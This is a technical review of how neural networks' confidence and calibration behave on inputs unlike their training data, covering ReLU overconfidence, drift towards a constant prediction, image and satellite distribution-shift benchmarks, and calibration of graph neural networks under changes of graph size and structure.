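Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviours, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants. The proof follows an input as it grows:

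1. Multiply an input **x** by a growing number α, so that it moves along a straight line away from zero.
2. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the score for class *k* is α(**v**ₖ · **x**) + *a*ₖ, where **v**ₖ holds the weights and *a*ₖ is the constant. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α.
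4. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

With two classes, confidence equals 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), where *z*, the logit, is the gap between the two scores. A logit of 2 gives 88% confidence. If the constants are zero and the input stays in the same region, multiplying the input by five raises the logit to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although scaling adds no evidence.

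*Temperature scaling*, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this. It divides every logit by a number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Dividing by five would bring the logit of 10 back to 2, but another fivefold increase in the input would raise it to 10 again.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values in images of random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers forced those values back into range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on nearly all the images.

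The same networks were less confident on more ordinary unfamiliar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on unscaled noise. Using low confidence to pick out the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.85. But searching for small changes to the noise that would raise confidence brought the average to 100% and the AUROC down to 0.035, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. So high-confidence mistakes are easy to find by searching, but these networks don't usually make them on strange images.

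Training can lower a network's confidence on some kinds of strange input. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on altered noise from 100% to 11%, but its confidence was still 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset.

Some other designs do produce less confident outputs far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training point's contribution to the class scores shrinks with its distance from the input. Far from every training point, all scores approach zero, so the classes become equally probable.

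### Why predictions often drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that unfamiliar inputs often push a network towards the best guess it could make without seeing the input at all. They call this guess the *optimal constant solution*. It is the fixed output *f* that minimises the average training loss,

*f*\* = argmin over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

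where the *y*ᵢ are the *N* correct training answers and *L* is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction.

They trained models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell the two apart, the closer the original model's predictions came to the constant.

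The evidence for transformers is weaker than for image networks. It comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews, and the shifted test set contained only reviews that a model had misclassified. Models tend to make less confident predictions on such reviews even without a shift, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

The drift seems to come from a weakening signal. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training makes the weights respond mainly to the limited set of directions that the features of training inputs occupy. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication produces smaller numbers, and this shrinkage builds up over successive layers. The biases stay the same, so they account for more of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would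 output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess.

They also partly explain this match in theory. In a simplified network with one bias at the end, the bias is determined by the labels of the training examples that the network separates least clearly. If those labels have the same mix as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant.

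They report two exceptions. Digit images altered by an adversary to cause errors produced larger features than ordinary images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained scattered bright and dark pixels. The photographs with scattered pixels also produced larger features, and the model predicted higher ages, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the strange input resembled something the network had learned to respond to.

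### Which result applies to which model

The two results can both be true because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep an input's direction and increase its size without limit, which strengthens the signal. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the features usually change direction and the signal weakens. Their theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size.

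A network's behavior outside its training range also depends on its architecture. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that normalization layers keep activations within bounds. Without them, a network with an unrestricted output can extend the last straight line of its fit forever. The researchers fitted small networks to *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, the ReLU network roughly followed the line 6*x* − 9, which gives 27 at *x* = 6 instead of the correct 36. The outputs of networks built from GELUs, a smoother unit common in transformers, also grew without limit.

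But normalization is not necessary for drift. Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization.

The theorem does not apply directly to a typical transformer trained on game moves or street directions. The transformer's inputs are tokens from a fixed list, which cannot be scaled up, and layer normalization before the output matrix usually limits how large the scores can get. That limit can still allow near-certainty, since with two options a score gap of 10 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 99.995%.

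The kind of internal fault may better predict whether confidence falls. When attention spreads too thinly over a long input, the head's output varies less from one input to another, much like the weakening signal in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so confidence might fall. In the maze model Stan, attention heads instead attended strongly to the wrong connection late in the input. The later layers would then receive a clear but wrong signal, and confidence might stay high. A graph network that adds messages from neighbouring nodes may come closer to the theorem's conditions, because a denser graph can produce larger sums.

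These are predictions, since Kang and colleagues did not test longer sequences or larger graphs. A tester therefore still has to measure confidence on the model in question.

### When drift is a warning and when it is silent

Even when a model drifts towards the constant, the warning depends on what the constant is. The table gives the constant for several kinds of training.

| Training task and loss | Best constant guess | What a user sees after full drift |
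|---|---|---|
| Name one of five equally common colours (cross-entropy) | 20% for each colour | Very low confidence |
| Answer yes or no, where 95% of training answers are "yes" (cross-entropy) | 95% "yes" | A confident "yes" |
| Predict a number (squared error) | The average training value | A plausible number with no sign of uncertainty |
| Predict a number and its likely spread (Gaussian likelihood) | The average value, with the spread of all training values | A wide margin of error |

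Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises a low probability on the right answer. A classifier that gives the same output for every input minimises this loss by assigning each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

The ball-swapping puzzle is a favourable case for detecting errors from low confidence. If the confidence of the transformer that Jung and colleagues tested falls all the way to chance at 20 to 40 swaps, the model should give each colour about 20%, and an alarm that triggers below 60% confidence would catch nearly every error. The model's accuracy is at chance, but that does not show whether its confidence falls too.

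A shortcut can keep a model's confidence from falling all the way to chance. If a model has lost the exact order of three objects but still tracks parity, its best guess assigns a probability of one third to each of the three orders with that parity. An alarm that triggers when confidence drops below 25%, a little above the one sixth expected from complete ignorance, would miss this failure.

Confidence is a much worse warning sign for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model learned from street maps on which 95% of pairs of places were connected. If its outputs drifted all the way to the training frequencies, it would answer "connected" with 95% confidence. On a larger map with many blocked streets, most of those answers could be wrong, and an alarm triggered by confidence below 90% would never go off. A monitor could instead measure how close the output probabilities are to the training frequencies.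 This would help if the model normally gives 99.9% on familiar maps, but not if it often gives 95% there too.

Predicted numbers can be just as misleading. A travel-time model whose output has drifted to the training average might predict 14 minutes for every long route. Rocha and colleagues note that a plausible constant like this arouses less suspicion than a prediction that grows out of control.

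Kang and colleagues show that a designer can make the constant output safe. They scored a classifier +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. Models trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the shift grew, and increasingly outscored standard classifiers. The standard classifiers never declined, because declining was never a correct answer in their training data, so they had no rule for acting on any drop in their confidence.

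To find out which case applies, a tester can calculate the training frequencies before running the model, then record the full output probabilities at each input size. Plotting average confidence and accuracy against size shows whether they fall together. The tester should calculate the AUROC and the calibration error separately at each size.

### What large tests of shifted images found

The largest tests of confidence away from the training data use images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty as inputs became more distorted. It used 16 kinds of distortion for photographs, each at five strengths, and also covered text and online advertising data.

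Accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably under stronger distortions. On the advertising data, it made the predicted probabilities worse.

*Deep ensembles* did best overall. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. Suppose five networks are each 99% confident in a yes-or-no answer, but three choose "yes" and two choose "no". The average for "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%, so their disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, but found that five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not do as well, so size alone does not explain the gain.

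An ensemble gives no warning when its members make the same mistake. In the ball puzzle, three networks that guess independently would all pick the same wrong colour for a given ball only 3.2% of the time. Networks that learned the same shortcut could agree on wrong answers much more often.

In several large tests since 2025, dataset shift tended to make models overconfident, but the results differ on how well the remedies work. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Ensembles of three models were still among the most effective remedies, and fine-tuning large pretrained models gave better calibration than training from scratch.

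For single models, temperature scaling worked better under shift when the calibration data included some unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the ordinary ones. Adding these images often worsened calibration on familiar images and tended to worsen it in ensembles. Another method adjusts confidence according to how far an input is from known examples in the network's internal representation. It helped a lot on mammograms, made little difference on many datasets, and sometimes did harm on tissue images.

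Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found an apparent exception to the general worsening of calibration. They compared three newer image models with three older ones on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The newer models were underconfident on familiar images. On one set of newly collected photographs, the newer models' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

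Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer models started out underconfident, so it brought them closer to calibration. This improvement does not show that they had become better at recognising unfamiliar images. Correcting their underconfidence beforehand could therefore worsen their calibration under shift. Under the strongest distortions, the calibration error of one newer model, EVA, was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. A tester can't see these effects from the calibration error alone, because it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

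The most worrying results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained image encoders, with small classifiers trained on top, under simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had nearly the same calibration error on clean images as general-purpose encoders (0.023 and 0.024). Under fairly heavy cloud, the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. At the heaviest cloud level, average accuracy was only 15%, but a rule that withholds low-confidence answers still accepted nearly all answers.

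The encoders' activations suggest why. Under disturbance, the satellite encoders' representations changed less than those of the general-purpose encoders, but lost just as much of the information the task needed. The small classifiers therefore received features that still looked fairly normal. A monitor that measures how far activations move could also miss such a failure.

Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles could not counteract the loss of calibration, which seems to contradict Roschewitz and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders fixed, so the members of an ensemble could differ only in how they used the same features. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, which can lose different information. The two studies also use different standards, since an ensemble can improve calibration without restoring it. A distance-aware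 classifier (a Gaussian process) roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

### Does a model need the exact rule to know its limits?

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from fitted networks, and distance scores estimate it from the positions of the training points. Rocha and colleagues argue that no such method, added to a model, can reliably identify which answers the training data settle for inputs far from that data. Whether an answer is settled depends on which rules are considered. The same data may leave it open if any smooth curve is possible, but settle it if the curve must repeat. In their view, only a model that commits to an exact rule can distinguish settled answers from open ones.

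They illustrate the argument with a pattern of ripples called a radial chirp, sin(*x*² + *y*²). Its value depends only on *u* = *x*² + *y*², the squared distance from the centre, and repeats whenever *u* increases by 2π, about 6.28. The 1,200 training points lie between radius 1 and 2.2, where *u* runs from 1 to 4.84. The distant queries lie between radius 2.2 and 4, where *u* runs from 4.84 to 16.

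A query at *u* = 8 counts as determined because it has the same answer as *u* = 1.72, which is inside the training range. A query at *u* = 6 has no such match. The determined queries lie in two bands, from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. These bands cover 6.27 of the 11.16 units (56.2%), and 56.3% of the queries in the experiment fell within them.

A program that searches through formulas recovered the exact rule from the training points and answered the determined queries correctly up to rounding. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the others. The networks' disagreement was about a quarter as large as their error, so anyone who took it as a margin of error would have been far too confident.

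Determined queries were farther from the nearest training point than the others, at 1.16 on average compared with 0.82. Assuming that nearer queries are more likely to be determined would therefore rank them backwards. Treating *larger* distance as the sign of a determined query gives an AUROC of 0.69. Ensemble disagreement also tended to be higher for determined queries, and treating larger disagreement as the sign gives an AUROC of 0.67.

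This clearly shows that distance from the data is different from lack of an answer. It is much weaker evidence against using distance to monitor a neural network, because the ensemble was badly wrong on both groups of queries and an alarm on both would have been correct. Rocha and colleagues count the alarms on determined queries as false, but those alarms would be false only for a system that has the exact rule. The same distinction applies to games and mazes. The rules determine the outcome of forty ball swaps, but that doesn't make a failing transformer's answer more reliable.

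A simple range check would also catch many of the ensemble's wrong outputs. The correct answers always lie between −1 and 1, and the training data cover almost all of that range. An average error above 4 means that typical outputs were far outside it.

Distance from the training data is never a good guide in this example, but how backwards its ranking is depends partly on where the queries stop. Distance grows with radius, so the positions of the bands are enough to calculate the AUROC, and this calculation gives the reported 0.69. If the queries had stopped at radius 3.68, the first determined band would have had an equally wide undetermined band on each side, and the AUROC would have been 0.5. If they had stopped at radius 3.3, it would have been 1.0, a perfectly backwards ranking.

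The 56.3% also depends on choosing to treat the rule's period of 2π as the only thing known about it. The training points cover just 0.61 of a period, so they could not show by themselves that the rule repeats. The period follows from the recovered formula, and anyone who accepts the whole formula can calculate the answer to every query.

A program that commits to an exact rule can also fail silently. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine function from its options, the search program returned a wrong formula with no warning. That formula beat its rivals by 64 units, more than the 27 that normally signal a clear winner. Its poor fit to the training data revealed the error, but the poor fit was easy to see because the data contained almost no noise. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for programs that certify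 an answer once all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. If the true rule was never among the hypotheses, the certificate is worthless, and the program does not detect the problem.

A second experiment by Rocha and colleagues is more relevant to neural networks. They built an ensemble to predict 1/*r*², which depends only on the distance *r* from the centre. The ensemble calculates *r* exactly and learns the rest. Its error was 0.046 at unfamiliar angles, about the same as on familiar inputs, but rose to 4.88 at unfamiliar distances. A monitor that treats unfamiliar angles and distances alike would either raise false alarms at new angles or miss the failures at new distances.

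An ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 at the unfamiliar distances, but the disagreement among its members was only 9% of that. The members had all extrapolated in nearly the same wrong direction, and shared mistakes like this make an ensemble's failures silent.

One remedy in *Certifying Interventional Agreement* is to compare the predictions that all the remaining hypotheses share with the true outcomes of fresh, randomly chosen queries. A single contradiction shows that the true rule is not among the hypotheses, but no number of matches proves that it is. A tester with a simulator can run the same kind of check on an ensemble before trusting its agreement on larger inputs.

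## Measuring calibration on graphs of a different size or structure

The photographs in these tests have a fixed format, but a street map, a maze or a molecule can have any number of parts. A *graph neural network* takes such an object as a graph. Each node starts with a list of numbers, called its features, that describe it. Each layer combines the numbers of a node's neighbours, usually by adding or averaging them, and uses the result to update the node's own numbers. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within three steps of it. To label nodes, the network applies a small classifier to each one. To label a whole graph, it first merges the numbers of all the nodes into a single list, a step called the *readout*.

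### Why a larger graph can be unfamiliar

A network can apply the same weights to a graph of 20 nodes or 2,000, so a user can run it on graphs far larger than those in training. Yehudai and colleagues, in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2021), traced failures on larger graphs to changes in local structure. The network computes each node's numbers only from its surroundings up to a few steps away. If large graphs contain surroundings that never occurred in small ones, the training data do not determine how the network treats them, and it can fit every small graph but still be wrong on large ones.

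If a graph grows from 50 nodes to 500 at constant density, a network that adds up the values of each node's neighbours gets sums roughly ten times as large. If the average number of neighbours stays constant instead, each node's surroundings may look much the same as before.

In *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025), the kind of task mattered as much as the size of the graph. The paper's program generates families of graphs containing communities, which are groups of nodes that keep their typical features and patterns of connection from one graph to the next. The researchers trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes. When the task was to name each node's community, accuracy fell by only about 2%. When it was to count the triangles in the whole graph, GIN, GPS and Neural Sheaf Diffusion all did well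 at the training sizes, but GIN failed on larger graphs. The other two still did well, although Neural Sheaf Diffusion ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

The answer for a single node depends mostly on its surroundings, which distant additions to the graph don't change. GraphUniverse also sets the average number of neighbours separately from the number of nodes, so nodes in its larger graphs need not have more neighbours. A whole-graph answer goes through the readout, whose input changes with the number of nodes even if every node's surroundings resemble those seen in training. Triangle counting may be especially hard. In a simple random graph where nodes have *d* neighbours on average, the expected number of triangles is about *d*³/6, however many nodes there are. A network whose output grows with the number of nodes would therefore count too many in a large graph. Van Langendonck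 and colleagues did not isolate the cause of GIN's failure.

They also changed the structure of the graphs. GIN was very sensitive to a change of 4 in the average number of neighbours if it had trained on graphs whose nodes had few neighbours. Increasing the share of edges that join nodes of the same community by 0.1 could lower a model's accuracy when that share started low, and raise it when the share started at a medium level. A tester therefore can't assume that a network will tolerate a change on one kind of graph because it tolerated the same change on another. All of these results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence fell when accuracy did.

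### The usual size test also changes the mix of classes

The standard way to measure calibration under size shift is to sort a collection of graphs by size, train on the smallest half and test on the largest tenth. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to two collections of chemical compounds (NCI1 and NCI109) and two of proteins (PROTEINS and D&D). Each collection has two classes.

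| Collection | Average nodes, smallest half | Average nodes, largest tenth | Class A, smallest half | Class A, largest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 20 | 61 | 62% | 19% |
| NCI109 | 20 | 61 | 62% | 21% |
| PROTEINS | 15 | 138 | 42% | 90% |
| D&D | 144 | 746 | 35% | 80% |

In all four collections, the more common class among the small graphs is the less common one among the large graphs. The test therefore changes class balance as well as graph size, and the change in class balance can ruin calibration by itself.

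Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on the small PROTEINS graphs, and that within each class its outputs are distributed the same way on large graphs as on small ones. From small graphs to large, the odds of class A to class B rise from 42:58 to 90:10, a factor of nearly 13. When the network predicts B with 80% confidence, it gives A odds of 1 to 4. On the large graphs those odds should be about 3.2 to 1, so the prediction is right only 24% of the time. When it predicts A with 80% confidence, it is right 98% of the time. The network is badly overconfident about B and underconfident about A, even though graph size hasn't changed its internal processing.

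The reversal also makes drift towards a constant more harmful. A network whose outputs drifted all the way to the training frequencies would answer "B" on D&D with 65% confidence and be right 20% of the time, and an alarm that triggers below 60% confidence would never go off.

A tester could separate the two effects by choosing large graphs with the same class balance as the small ones, but these collections are too small for that to work well. The largest tenth of PROTEINS has 112 graphs, of which only 11 are in class B. Matching the training balance would leave about 19 graphs. For mazes or other graphs that a program can generate, the tester can make enough of each class at every size.

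### Averaging over random anchors

Trivedi and colleagues used this test to evaluate G-ΔUQ, a method that gets several different predictions out of one network. It does so by giving the network a random reference point, called an *anchor*. Instead of a vector *x*, the network receives *x* − *c* together with *c*, where *c* is the anchor. During training the anchor keeps changing while the right answer stays the same, so the network has to learn to give that answer from many starting points. At test time, the method works as follows:

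1. Run the network on the same graph with ten different anchors.
2. Average the ten probabilities for the chosen class to get a mean, μ.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much the answer depends on the anchor.
4. Report μ(1 − *s*) as the confidence.

Suppose five anchors lead to a probability of 95% and five to 55%. The mean is 75% and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the reported confidence is 0.75 × (1 − 0.21), or about 59%. If all ten had given 75%, the confidence would have stayed at 75%. The choice of anchor should make little difference on familiar graphs and more on strange ones. As with a deep ensemble, there is no warning if all the predictions share the same mistake.

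The anchor can enter at different stages, as a set of random node features, a node's representation from a middle layer, or another graph's pooled representation after the readout. The last option also works with an already trained network, because only the final classifier needs retraining.

The next table shows results on the largest tenth of the graphs in each collection, with anchors after the last layer. Each number is an average over three network designs, each trained ten times.

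| Collection | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, anchors | ECE, plain | ECE, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| NCI109 | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| PROTEINS | 71.9% | 72.1% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| D&D | 66.9% | 74.8% | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Anchors lowered the calibration error in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and collection, but considerable error remained. The differences are uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. For one design on D&D, the error with anchors was 0.095 with a standard deviation of 0.102. Trivedi and colleagues report these measures only on the large graphs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the change in size worsened results with or without anchors.

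A classifier that always predicted the more common class among the large graphs would score between 79% and 90%, higher than any average accuracy in the table.

The choice of stage can greatly affect the results. On D&D, the same design reached 79.5% accuracy with anchors after the last layer but only 9.3% with anchors in the first layer, where its calibration error was 0.59. A tester would need labelled large graphs to discover this. The later version of the study, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues, 2024), leaves D&D out of the size test and describes poor choices of layer as generally not too harmful, but the D&D result is a clear exception.

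### Changes of structure and content

The later version focuses on two other kinds of shift. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. In *concept shift*, that relation changes too, for example when a colour that went with one answer in training now goes with another. The table gives the calibration error with no further correction.

| Task and what changes | Covariate, plain | Covariate, anchors | Concept, plain | Concept, anchors |
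|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of scientific papers; number of links | 0.348 | 0.141 | 0.307 | 0.130 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs; colour | 0.551 | 0.423 | 0.439 | 0.334 |
| Small pattern attached to a base graph; type of base | 0.329 | 0.342 | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| Sentiment of sentences as graphs; length | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.288 | 0.277 |

Anchors helped most on the papers, where the network labels individual nodes. They also raised accuracy there under covariate shift, from 47.0% to 51.8%. They made almost no difference on the sentences, where the change is closest to a size shift.

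Trivedi and colleagues turned pictures of digits into graphs of small image patches, trained networks on upright digits, and tested them on rotated ones. As the rotation increased in steps to 40 degrees, a plain network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 67.9% and its calibration error rose from 0.038 to 0.245. Temperature scaling fitted on upright digits reduced the error at 40 degrees only slightly, to 0.233. Training with anchors reduced it to 0.162 but also lowered accuracy to 63.6%. Combining several networks trained with anchors lowered the error to 0.114.

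GPS, a graph transformer, is a more powerful design than the plain network. It was more accurate on upright digits and slightly more accurate on digits rotated 40 degrees, but its calibration error on the rotated digits was higher, at 0.273.

Better calibration also does not guarantee that low confidence will be a better warning of unfamiliar graphs. Trivedi and colleagues tested whether low confidence could pick out graphs from the shifted set. Networks trained with anchors had a higher AUROC than plain networks in four of eight tests and a lower one in the other four. In one test that changed the size of the graphs, training with anchors lowered the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.691, although applying anchors to an already trained network raised it to 0.829. In both sentence tests, the AUROC was about 0.35 with or without anchors. The networks therefore tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar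 sentences, and an alarm for low confidence would have picked out mostly familiar ones. This AUROC measures how well low confidence identifies unfamiliar graphs rather than wrong answers, so it does not show directly how many errors an alarm would catch.

The extra running time depends on where the anchors enter the network. On the coloured digits, a plain network took 25.8 seconds to run on the test data. Adding anchors in the first layer increased this to 181.5 seconds, because the whole network has to run ten times. Adding them after the readout increased it to 28.0 seconds and added about 0.15% to the number of weights. Each training pass took as long as before, but training went on for 50 more passes. A three-network ensemble took 59.4 seconds to run and three times as long to train.

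### The calibration slope

These experiments measure how wrong a model's confidence is, but they don't predict whether it will be too high or too low. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) derives a formula that predicts this for a very simple graph network that labels nodes.

Each node belongs to one of two equally common classes, + and −. Its feature is *r* for class + or −*r* for class −, with random noise of variance *v* added. Each neighbour has the same class as the node with probability *h*, so *h* is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. The network averages the features of a node's *d* neighbours and multiplies by a fixed number *a* to get the logit. It predicts + if the logit is positive and − if it is negative, with confidence σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), where *t* is the logit's absolute value.

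The derivation compares this confidence with the real chance of being right:

1. For a node in class +, each neighbour contributes *r* with probability *h* and −*r* otherwise, so the average is (2*h* − 1)*r*.
2. Two things make the average vary: the mix of classes among the neighbours and the noise. Together they give it a variance of (4*h*(1 − *h*)*r*² + *v*)/*d*.
3. With many neighbours, the logit is close to normally distributed. Its mean is *m* = *a*(2*h* − 1)*r* for class + and −*m* for class −. Its variance, *s*², is *a*² times the variance in step 2.
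4. Dividing the two bell curves at the point *t* gives odds of *e* raised to the power 2*mt*/*s*² in favour of +. The chance that the answer is right is therefore σ(κ*t*), where κ = 2*m*/*s*².

κ is the *calibration slope*. The network's confidence is σ(*t*), but it is right with probability σ(κ*t*), so it is calibrated if κ is 1, overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. Temperature scaling changes the confidence to σ(*t*/*T*), which equals the true probability at every *t* if *T* = 1/κ.

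Suppose someone has chosen *a* so that κ is 1 on the training graph, where the same-class share is *h*ₛ. On a new graph with share *h*ₜ and the same average number of neighbours,

κ = (2*h*ₜ − 1)(1 + 4*h*ₛ(1 − *h*ₛ)ρ) / [(2*h*ₛ − 1)(1 + 4*h*ₜ(1 − *h*ₜ)ρ)]

where ρ = *r*²/*v* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise.

### When the same-class share falls from 0.9 to 0.7

Take ρ = 1. The formula gives

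κ = (0.4 × 1.36) / (0.8 × 1.84) = 0.544 / 1.472 ≈ 0.37

The best temperature is therefore about 2.7. Answers given at 90% confidence have a logit of 2.2. Dividing this by 2.7 gives 0.81, so only about 69% of them are right. At 99% confidence, about 85% are right.

A direct calculation gives the same result. With *r* = 1, *v* = 1 and 20 neighbours per node, the average on the training graph has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.068. Calibration then requires *a* = 2 × 0.8/0.068, or about 23.5. On the new graph, the logit has a mean of 9.4 and a variance of 50.9, and 2 × 9.4/50.9 is again 0.37.

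The formula also agrees with Bahi's simulations. For a training share of 0.8 and new shares from 0.55 to 0.9, the measured slope matched the predicted one. Over a range of shares and noise levels, the predicted temperature differed from the best measured one by 0.11 on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.99.

The paper states that κ reduces to (2*h*ₜ − 1)/(2*h*ₛ − 1) when features have no noise, but under its own formula this is the limit for very noisy features. In the example, κ is 0.5 when the noise is much larger than the signal and about 0.21 when there is no noise.

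### Which changes produce overconfidence

If edges join nodes of the same class less consistently, as in the example, the network becomes overconfident. The signal weakens and the mix of neighbours varies more, but the network still processes the average as if it came from the training graph. The reverse change makes the network underconfident. If the share rises from 0.7 to 0.9, κ is 2.7, and answers given at 90% confidence are right 99.7% of the time.

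At a share of 0.5, κ is zero and answers are right half the time at every confidence level. Below 0.5, κ is negative. If the share falls from 0.9 to 0.4, answers at 90% confidence are right only about 41% of the time, and more confident answers are more likely to be wrong. No positive temperature can fix this, because temperature scaling never changes which class the network predicts.

Noisier features always push the network towards overconfidence. If the noise variance doubles while the same-class share stays at 0.9, κ falls to 1.36/2.36, or 0.58. On five real graphs, Bahi found that confidence rose relative to accuracy as noise increased, as the theory predicts. The paper describes the gap between confidence and accuracy as never changing sign, but on one graph it went from 7 percentage points of underconfidence to 57 of overconfidence.

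The number of neighbours also affects κ. The paper calls κ independent of this number, but the number cancels out of the formula only if both graphs have the same average. Otherwise κ is multiplied by the new average divided by the old one. In the *GRAIN* graphs, for example, the average tripled as the graphs grew. If everything else stayed the same, κ would be about 3 for a network that averages over each node's neighbours. The network would become underconfident because it would have more evidence for each answer, but averaging discards the number of neighbours that supplied it.

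If the network adds the features of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, and each neighbour brings independent information, the logit grows in proportion to the evidence. The number of neighbours then doesn't affect calibration, so larger sums on a denser graph need not mean overconfidence. If the neighbours mostly repeat each other, the larger sums overstate the evidence.

The formula does not include the total number of nodes, so this network's calibration should not change when a graph grows but keeps the same local structure. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that Van Langendonck and colleagues found for labelling nodes.

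### Correcting confidence with and without labels

For a tester who knows the right answers on some of the new graph, the correction is easy: try different temperatures and keep the one that makes confidence fit those answers best. Without labels, the tester has to estimate how accurate the network is. Bahi's method for this, STAC, has three steps:

1. Make two estimates of accuracy on the new graph. One is the share of answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on the training graph. The other is how often the network's answers agree after small random changes to the features and edges.
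2. Keep the lower estimate.
3. Choose the temperature at which average confidence equals that estimate.

On artificial graphs with noisier features, STAC worked fairly well, reducing the calibration error from 0.203 to 0.100. A temperature fitted on the training graph gave an error of 0.191, and one fitted with the new labels gave 0.024.

The real graphs gave a different result when Bahi added noise to their features and measured the calibration error. These graphs include a network of words from a text about the Roman Empire, a network of products and a grid from the game Minesweeper.

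| Graph | No correction | STAC | Temperature from training graph | Temperature from new labels | Same-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.022 | 5% |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 38% |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 59% |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.020 | 68% |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 84% |

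STAC made calibration worse on all five graphs. On amazon-ratings, it estimated the network's accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, then set the temperature so that average confidence matched the estimate. Confidence was therefore 43 percentage points too high, which accounts for nearly all of the calibration error of 0.432.

Bahi argues that a temperature fitted on the training graph must fail under shift, because the training graph contains no information about the new one. In these results, however, the fitted temperature did better than both STAC and no correction on four of the five graphs. One explanation is that the networks were miscalibrated even before the shift, so the temperature still removed part of the error.

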